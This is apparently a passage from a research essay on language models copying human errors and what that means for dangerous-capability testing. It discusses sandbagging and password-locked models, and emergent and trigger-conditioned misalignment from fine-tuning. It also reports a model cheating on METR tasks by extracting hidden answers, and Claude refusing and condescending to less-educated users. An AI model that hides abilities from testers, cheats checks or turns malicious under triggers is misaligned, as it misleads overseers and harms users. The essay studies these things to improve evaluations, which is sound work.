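Naming the weakness may help in other subjects too. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) gave models a list of the mathematical skills a student had kept and lost. They found that prompts could suppress some skills while preserving others, though how well this worked depended on the model.

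### Training a weaker student

Fine-tuning gives more control than prompts do. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, combined a strong language model with a weak one. The strong one was an ordinary Llama model with 3 or 8 billion parameters. For the weak one, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on wrong solutions that GPT-4o had written, some based on misunderstood concepts and others on slips in procedure. Before each token, their method averages the scores (z) that the two models give to every possible token:

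z = (1 − p) × z(weak) + p × z(strong)

The setting p runs from 0 to 1 and controls the simulated student's ability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the strong model gives the right one a probability of 95% while the weak model gives it 20%. The combined system gives the right answer a probability of 42% at p = 0.25, 69% at p = 0.5 and 87% at p = 0.75. At p = 0.25, the system usually answers wrongly even though the strong model heavily favours the right answer.

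On multiple-choice mathematics questions, accuracy rose with every increase in p, whether the researchers used three, five or seven levels of ability. With prompts that described the levels in words, weaker students sometimes outscored stronger ones. When the prompt instead listed what each student knew, the student who knew the least scored highest, perhaps because the long lists distracted the model.

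The improvement was smaller in simulating where students go wrong. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation between simulated and real question difficulty was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the best prompt. Adding a small model provides some of the benefit, regardless of what it has learned. Without the training on errors, answers to science questions were closer to real students' answers on one measure and further away on two others.

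*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to hold a misconception became worse at solving problems correctly, because they applied the error where it didn't belong. They learned misconceptions only from worked solutions, not from final answers alone.

### Do base models imitate mistakes better?

All the simulated students above came from post-trained models, which Kang and colleagues found to be worse than base models at predicting human dialogue. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared how much probability the two kinds of model gave to the responses of 208,021 participants in transcripts of psychology experiments. Base models did better in almost every comparison, whether the post-training was for instructions, reasoning or images. The differences were small, averaging 0.11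 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning, but they have grown in newer models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts that cause predictable errors, and that base models learn these shortcuts. They suggest that post-training then overwrites the shortcuts, because it trains models to answer correctly rather than to match people.

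Several of their results fit the idea that training for correct answers removes human errors. Reasoning experiments showed one of the two largest gaps between base and post-trained models. Post-trained models' top predictions also matched people's responses less often than the base models' did, so the gap isn't only due to excess certainty, which wouldn't change how often the top prediction matches. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on participants' responses became better at predicting people in experiments it hadn't seen, by 0.28 standard deviations.

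Other results don't fit as well. The other large gap was in psycholinguistics, which Binz and colleagues instead attribute to base models being models of human language. Their measure also combines right and wrong responses, so it doesn't show that base models are better at predicting mistakes in particular.

A stronger objection comes from a task in which matching a distribution is the goal. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' repeated choices were from a target distribution, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models in all three families tested, though they should have done better if post-training simply made models better at succeeding. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model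 to 0.32 after training on demonstrations, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training on rewards for verifiably correct answers. Much of that increase came before the model was rewarded for correctness, so post-training must also reduce variety for some other reason.

The post-trained models may still be able to predict what people would say. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested this with 59 survey questions about the economy. In one condition, models answered as individual respondents, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, models estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the distance from the real survey results on the same scale from 0 to 1.

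| Model | Answering as individuals: base | Answering as individuals: post-trained | Estimating percentages: base | Estimating percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Base models were better at answering as individuals, and post-trained models were usually better at estimating. The post-trained models also roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models understated them by about 30%. The base models' advantage shouldn't be overstated, because giving every option the same percentage would score 0.27.

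The same difference may apply to mistakes as to opinions. If so, an assistant should be better at estimating how many fifth-graders will miss a question than at answering like one of them. GPT-4.1's inflated forecasts in chemistry suggest that such estimates won't always be accurate. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models are more accurate than instruction-tuned models on questions where people disagree, but less accurate where people agree. A question that half the pupils get wrong is one where people disagree.

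Kang and colleagues had a base model write several possible replies and an instruction-tuned model pick one without changing it. This gave the best overall accuracy and variety in their conversation tests. In a simulation of students, though, an instruction-tuned model that tends to pick sensible replies could filter out the mistakes.

### Less accurate answers for less educated users

An assistant might also give worse answers unasked, because the user seems less able. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models endorsed more misconceptions when users appeared less educated. They called this sandbagging, though a difference in accuracy doesn't show that it was deliberate. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that the earlier study compared only "very educated" with "very uneducated" users and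 reported no baseline. The models might therefore have done worse for one group or better for the other.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues added a baseline by giving GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions both alone and after a short biography of the user. On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. On ordinary science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear only for Claude, and GPT-4's was small enough to be due to chance. The largest drops were for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. For some highly educated users, Claude was more accurate with the biography than without it.

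Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. It refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences". In other replies, Claude seems to have imitated the user. It wrote some of them in exaggerated dialect, and one included a stage direction about speaking broken English.

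Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest a different cause. People who rate answers on subjects they know little about may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. Training on such ratings could teach a model to repeat misconceptions to users who are likely to hold them. That would explain why the drop was clearer on TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions. A model that imitated the user should also miss more science questions. Claude did, but GPT-4 hardly did. Whichever explanation is right, the models gave some users wrong answers to questions they answered correctly for others.

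All three models are several generations old, so it is unclear whether current assistants do the same. The biographies were also rather exaggerated, so the effect on real users may be smaller. But assistants that remember details from earlier conversations can infer a user's education without a biography in the prompt.

### What a model learns from wrong advice

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers can make it malicious as well as inaccurate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on correct answers in one field behaved normally, but those fine-tuned on incorrect answers in one field gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make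 money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Betley and colleagues had earlier found this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in models trained to write insecure code.

Bad car advice could have this effect if the model treats it as evidence about the speaker. A speaker who knows nothing about cars will still be right occasionally. If that happened once in 100 answers, the chance of 6,000 wrong answers in a row would be about 1 in 10²⁶. Such a run therefore suggests that the speaker is wrong on purpose, much as a score far below chance suggests that a test-taker knows the answers. In ordinary text, people who give bad advice on purpose are often villains or jokers, and a villain might well recommend robbing a bank.

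Wang and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which a model learns many characters in pretraining and fine-tuning strengthens those that make the wrong answers more probable. They looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Jiao and colleagues used on Maia-2, and identified the ten of its 2.1 million features that most strongly influenced malicious behaviour. The most important, which they call the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made them less so. Several others were linked to sarcasm, and one to descriptions of what not to do.

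A sarcastic adviser knows the good advice and says the opposite, so these features fit the idea of a speaker who errs on purpose. The evidence from reasoning models is more direct. After Wang and colleagues rewarded them for wrong answers, some described themselves in their written reasoning as a "bad boy persona". Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

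However, the toxic persona doesn't seem to cause the wrong answers. Adding it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features produced factual errors. The search was also unlikely to find a feature for an honest but ignorant speaker, because Wang and colleagues kept only the features that made the model most malicious. Such a feature could have become more active in training and still been excluded. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers that real pupils gave in good faith would help to separate the effects of ignorance and malice. If those answers caused much less malice than invented ones with the same error rate, the apparent motive would matter and not just the errors.

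The harmful behaviour was easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that gave malicious answers after training on insecure code, this time using correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. A few good answers about health can't have taught the model much about other subjects, so it had probably never lost the ability to behave normally.

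The malicious behaviour can survive in the same way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour also seemed normal until the prompt asked for answers in the form of code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts.

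Their experiments also bear on whether the model infers a motive. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment when users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, which gave the assistant an innocent reason to write it. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on these examples became misaligned when the test prompt mentioned an educational purpose. So the innocent reason limited the bad behaviour to certain contexts but didn't prevent it.

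They found the same with inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training data that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. The trained models behaved well on ordinary questions, but instructions worded like the training one could bring the bad behaviour back, even when those instructions meant the opposite. A model that had understood why the speaker was giving wrong answers shouldn't react this way. These models seem to have linked the behaviour partly to the wording of the training prompts.

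## What does this mean for tests of dangerous capabilities?

Developers test whether new models could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and they choose safeguards partly based on the results. For example, OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. If errors copied from experts had made Astra look weaker than it is, OpenAI might have released it with fewer safeguards.

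Passing a dangerous-capability test is good evidence that a model has the capability, provided it didn't cheat or remember the answer. Failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the result shows only what the model did with one prompt, one set of tools and a limited number of attempts. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), behavioural tests put a lower bound on a model's capability but give no upper bound unless the model cooperates. We can't count on an imitation-trained model to cooperate, because its training favours likely outputs over good ones.

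Testers therefore use capability elicitation, which means prompting, training or equipping a model so that a test shows the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one test configuration if it omits how testers elicited them.

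A model might also underperform to influence what people do with the test result, but copied errors can lower its score even if it has no such aim.

### How copied errors lower a score

In a hacking test, the model may have to extend a badly written program or start in a folder of someone else's careless code. It may then write careless code itself, as Codex did after buggy examples. To check for this, a tester can fix the faults that don't affect the task and run the test again. Another run with expert code in an unusual style would show whether the model simply does worse with unfamiliar input.

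The prompt can also imply a weak author, for instance through hasty wording or by describing the user as a novice. The tester can keep the task fixed and vary only the clues about skill, as with Maia-2's ratings, then retest the best-scoring prompt on new questions to confirm its score.

The effect of temperature is easier to check but easy to misread. In a task like the chess trap, the right answer has a probability of 40% and one popular wrong answer has 60%. A model near temperature zero always fails this task, but ten attempts at temperature 1 will include at least one success 99.4% of the time. When the errors are spread across many different wrong answers, a low temperature usually raises the score. A tester who tries only one temperature can't tell which kind of task this is.

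UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass rates as the main statistic in the institute's pre-release tests of models. The usual one is pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. This reveals abilities that show up only occasionally, but it suits some tests better than others. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. An attacker benefits from ten attempts only if they can tell which one worked or are able to try them all.

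In long tasks, the model's own early mistakes are a further problem. A tester can return to the first mistake in a failed run and continue from there twice, once with the mistake corrected but still recorded in the context, and once with the record deleted as well. If the model does better after the deletion, reading its own error contributed to the failure.

### Models with a known hidden ability

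These checks can show that a score is too low, but not how much ability remains hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building models whose hidden ability they could measure.

They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt can reasonably tell a model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't reasonably include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply much of the ability the test is meant to measure.

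To make a password-locked model, researchers trained a language model of about 7 billion parameters to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a weaker model's answers when it didn't. In most tasks, the weaker model had only a billion parameters. The password was an ordinary sentence saying that the problem was special. Most of the prompts without it contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn to recognize the right one.

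Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the strong performance without the password. They fine-tuned the locked models on good demonstrations, mostly from GPT-4, and scored their answers at temperature zero.

| Task | Problems | Effect of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | A few restored nearly all the ability |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | A few restored nearly all the ability |
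| Explaining the fault in a program | 3,726 | A few helped a lot, but more never restored all the ability |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | A few hundred restored most of the ability |

On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. A fifth task, in which small models applied a series of invented functions to numbers, tested whether it matters when in training a model acquires its lock.

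The explanations of faulty programs fell short because of the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong model on this task with rewards, and it outperformed models that had learned only from the reference explanations. When they used the strong model's answers as demonstrations instead, the locked model recovered almost completely.

The recovery also spread to problems the demonstrations didn't cover. In mathematics, demonstrations from one topic or one level of difficulty worked as well as demonstrations from all of them. When the researchers locked a model on both mathematics and programming, training on one also restored the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, though such models were less securely locked to begin with. Transfer between groups of multiple-choice subjects was less consistent.

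In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that take less compute. They tested ordinary password-locked models and models whose internal activations were disrupted whenever the password was missing. Prompting restored the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but adding a vector to the activations did not. In programming, only fine-tuning restored the ability of the disrupted models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

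### One demonstration, and gains in ordinary models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation on larger models. They trained two copies of Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless a trigger was present. One copy did this on many tasks, and the other did it only on hacking challenges. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies and several ordinary models on one correct solution, repeated many times. The table shows some of the gains in accuracy.

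| Model | Subject of the demonstration | Subject of the test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked on hacking only | Hacking | Hacking | 35 |
| Locked on hacking only | Reasoning puzzles | Hacking | 0 |
| Locked on many tasks | Science | Hacking | 17 |
| Locked on many tasks | Science | Noughts and crosses | 41 |
| Ordinary Devstral model | Science | Science | 10 |
| Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning puzzles | Reasoning puzzles | 10 |
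| Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | Reasoning puzzles | 10 |

A demonstration from the task itself restored both locked models to full performance. Demonstrations from other tasks often helped the broadly locked model but didn't help the narrowly locked one at hacking. So the easy transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found isn't guaranteed, and testers shouldn't assume that examples from a harmless subject will bring out a dangerous ability.

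Prompts were less reliable than training. The researchers tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, some irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Many prompts helped ordinary models as much as locked ones, and the broadly locked model gained less from them than ordinary Llama-3.1-8B did.

A gain after training doesn't prove that the ability was hidden, either. The model whose hacking ability was locked improved by only 13 points when it received its trigger but by 35 points after training, so training did more than unlock the ability. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, because the demonstration supplied the answer, as the dictionary did. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model trained on one winning game could win again by repeating the moves from that game.

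The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the stage of training at which the model scored best on the test itself. This bias matters more for a gain of 10 points than for one of 35.

### How similar are locked models to ordinary imitators?

A password-locked model has learned by imitation to copy two experts of different skill, and the password determines which one it copies. Maia-2's rating input works in much the same way, determining the skill of the chess players it imitates. Jiao and colleagues recovered many of its better moves at low ratings by retraining only the output layer. A base model learns from writers of every skill level, and their style and subject are clues to how skilled they are.

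In a variation closer to these natural clues, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. A few good solutions in the Spanish format restored its performance there, although the training that locked the model had included none.

The locked model still differs from an ordinary one in important ways. It had recently practised the strong answers, and a single clue separated them cleanly from the weak ones. An ordinary model may have seen expert work on a subject only rarely, mixed with mediocre work that looks similar. Greenblatt and colleagues expect hidden abilities to be less prominent in such a model and so to need more demonstrations to bring out. They consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about intentional ones.

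The experiments with invented functions give a rough idea of how much this might matter. Small models that learned good and bad answers together from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned the good answers first and the lock later. Ordinary pretraining resembles the first case because it mixes good and bad text. Even in that case the models needed few demonstrations, but the task was very simple.

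The locked models copied small language models, whose mistakes differ from people's. A more realistic test would lock a model to the answers of real novices, such as the beginners' Java programs that Keramati and colleagues collected, and count how many expert programs it takes to unlock it. If human errors are easier for a language model to learn, as Burns and colleagues suspect, they might also be harder to remove.

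### When the demonstrators are worse than the model

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a form of imitation learning, so it can teach the model the demonstrators' errors. For example, a model might be able to solve 80% of a set of tasks but solve only 10% when prompted, while the demonstrators solve 40%. Ordinary training on enough of their answers, right and wrong, pushes the model's score towards 40%. The tester sees the score quadruple and may think it now reflects the model's full ability, although the model could solve twice as many tasks.

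Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning locked models on answers from Llama-7B, which was better than the models the locked models had learned to imitate but worse than the locked models were with the password. After fine-tuning, the locked models were better than Llama-7B but often still far worse than they were with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Similarly, students in the weak-to-strong experiments corrected some of their supervisors' errors and copied others.

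*What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the stronger claim that imitation can't make a model better than whoever it copies. The Llama-7B results contradict this. Even if the demonstrators don't cap the model's score at their own level, they can still lower it, which is what matters to a tester.

In 2024 Anthropic looked for dangerous biological and cyber abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results weaken the conclusions from such a test. If Claude 3 was more capable than the earlier version, it could have copied some of its failures after fine-tuning from that version.

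A few poor demonstrations might do less harm than many. On two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning locked models on a few of the weak model's answers raised their accuracy above the level they reached after training on many. But Greenblatt and colleagues treat this small effect as a quirk of their locking method. Stopping training early also did little to improve the results with Llama-7B.

Leaving out wrong demonstrations is a better remedy, but someone must be able to recognise them. When no available expert can solve a problem, people could write correct solutions to easier problems, and training on those might bring out the model's ability on harder ones. This worked in mathematics for locked models, but good answers were unusually easy to bring out in those models.

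A tester can also repeat the fine-tuning with better and worse demonstrators to measure how much their skill affects the model's score. If the score keeps rising as the demonstrators improve, even the best of them may still be limiting the model.

### Training on reward

Reinforcement learning avoids copying demonstrators because it scores the model's own attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues used several versions of it, including expert iteration. In each round, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random.

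If the model solves 1% of the problems at first, about 6 of the 640 answers will be right. Random wrong answers fill the other 58 places in the training data, but about 10% of the data are still correct, ten times the model's own rate. If the model then learns to solve 10% of the problems, the next round will produce about 64 right answers, enough to fill all the places. If the model never gets an answer right, this process has no right answers to train it on.

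In the experiments, training with rewards restored most of the locked model's ability to write programs and explain faults, but only when the weak model it imitated was good enough. The billion-parameter model was so poor at mathematics that the locked model imitating it rarely found a correct solution to learn from. Starting with a few demonstrations of middling quality and then switching to rewards often worked faster than using rewards alone. These demonstrations only had to get the model to succeed occasionally, so their errors did less harm.

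Developers now train leading models heavily with rewards, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Much of the elicitation in those subjects therefore happens before any safety test begins. Copied errors should be less common there because training has penalised them directly.

Other dangerous abilities are harder to reward. Nobody can automatically check whether a plan for a biological experiment would work, or whether a message would persuade a particular person. A developer can ask people or other models to judge these outputs, but the model being trained then learns to satisfy the judge, even where the judge is wrong. If the demonstrators or judges were weak, that is still a reason to distrust a low score on these abilities.

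Training with rewards also makes test results harder to interpret. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that rewards alone mainly make the model more likely to give answers it could already reach, while rewards combined with search, interaction or new information can create abilities. A higher score after such training doesn't show that the model already had the ability, but it does show that an attacker with the same resources could get it, which may be what the developer needs to know.

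Training on reward can also inflate scores. METR (2026), which tests AI models, estimated the length of software task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, so the estimate depended on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
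|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If the cheating runs count as successes, the result isn't a safe lower bound, because the model may be unable to do the tasks without cheating. If they count as failures, the result may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. An imitator's copied errors can only make the result too low.

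### What guidance and system cards say

In its example guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) asks testers to fine-tune a model at least enough that it follows instructions and uses tools well, and to use the model's highest-scoring version. Testers should then sort the remaining failures into spurious and real ones. Spurious failures, such as refusals or giving up early, have an easy fix that works across tasks, so testers should correct them or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, still count as failures if testers can't fix them on a separate set of practice tasks. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses.

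Copied errors fit this scheme badly. By METR's criteria, an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot a spurious failure caused by the model's habits. Such a person would probably miss a model repeating a misconception common among chemists, and a chemist might classify it as faulty reasoning. The error would then count as a real limitation even if a different prompt would remove it. One of METR's warning signs could help, though, since METR treats a low success rate on easy tasks as possible evidence of poor elicitation.

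The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published more recent guidance in 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends developing prompts and settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another, with 70–80% of the questions for development and 20–30% for the final test as a starting point. Testers should record the temperature, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. They should also repeat each question and read transcripts, especially of failures.

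These records would help another team recognise when a score was low because of temperature or a poor prompt. But the network's advice on elicitation is mostly about prompts and settings, and doesn't address the quality of demonstrations. The network also notes that elicitation doesn't have to aim for a model's maximum performance. A company that wants to know how a model will perform for its customers should test it under the conditions they use it in, including with carelessly written prompts.

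Failing to find an ability means little unless the same method can find it in a model that has it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) therefore calls for a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. Suppose a method finds an ability in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A negative result then reduces the odds that the ability is present to about a tenth of their previous value. If the method finds only 30% of real cases, a negative result reduces the odds to only about three-quarters of their previous value. METR suggests using a password-locked model as a control, but this may overstate how well the method works if ordinary hidden abilities are harder to bring out.

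Developers describe some of their elicitation in public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which the developer promises to use fine-tuning, optimised prompts and useful tools, and to match its effort to the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers scored this part at 75% and asked for details such as the amount of compute used for fine-tuning.

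For the August release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". More reasoning should raise most scores. It may also reduce copying, since the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested ignored errors in their own earlier answers. But the highest score OpenAI measured is only a lower bound on what the model could do with better prompts, tools or training.

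Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 alongside a "helpful-only" version, which developers use in tests because it rarely refuses harmful requests. Even that version was far from able to run an influence operation by itself. Testing both versions separates refusal from inability, which testing only the released model could not do. It doesn't remove copied errors, because a model that complies with a request can still give a common wrong answer.

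### Does this matter for post-trained models?

There is a good case that copied errors now matter little. Post-training pushes models towards correct answers so strongly that GPT-5.4 scored 97% on a reading test when it was supposed to answer like a child. Telling an assistant that it is an expert rarely helps, which suggests that it doesn't underperform much by default. Most of the spurious failures that METR lists have other causes, such as refusals, missing information and software bugs. Better tools or more time to reason may therefore raise a score much more than removing poor examples from the prompt.

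Poor text doesn't always lower performance. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports that putting a weaker model's wrong drafts in a stronger model's context during reinforcement learning brought out abilities that ordinary prompts had not. The drafts seem to have led the stronger model to try solutions it otherwise wouldn't have. But the experiment covered only one pair of models and one subject, and it trained the stronger model with rewards, so it doesn't show that wrong drafts are harmless in an ordinary test.

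The reading test was also very easy for GPT-5.4, while tests of dangerous capabilities are most informative near the limit of what a model can do. If a poor context halves the odds of a correct answer, a model that was right 97% of the time falls only to 94%, but one that was right 50% of the time falls to 33%. Long tasks magnify small losses too. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a fall from 97% to 94% per step lowers the chance of finishing from 74% to about 55%.

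There is evidence that post-trained models still respond to such cues. Claude 3 Opus answered science questions less accurately for users with little education. Fine-tuned models that otherwise seemed normal gave harmful answers when the prompt resembled their training data. These models were older or specially trained, so we can't infer from them how large the effect is in the current leading models.

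Copied errors probably account for little of the capability that tests miss when a leading model does tasks with automatic checks. They deserve more attention in base models and lightly trained open models, in tasks that only experts can judge, and wherever testers fine-tune a model on the work of people or models it may have surpassed. Testers could measure the effect directly by giving a current model the same difficult tasks in careless and expert contexts, with identical tools, time and instructions, and reporting the difference alongside the score.
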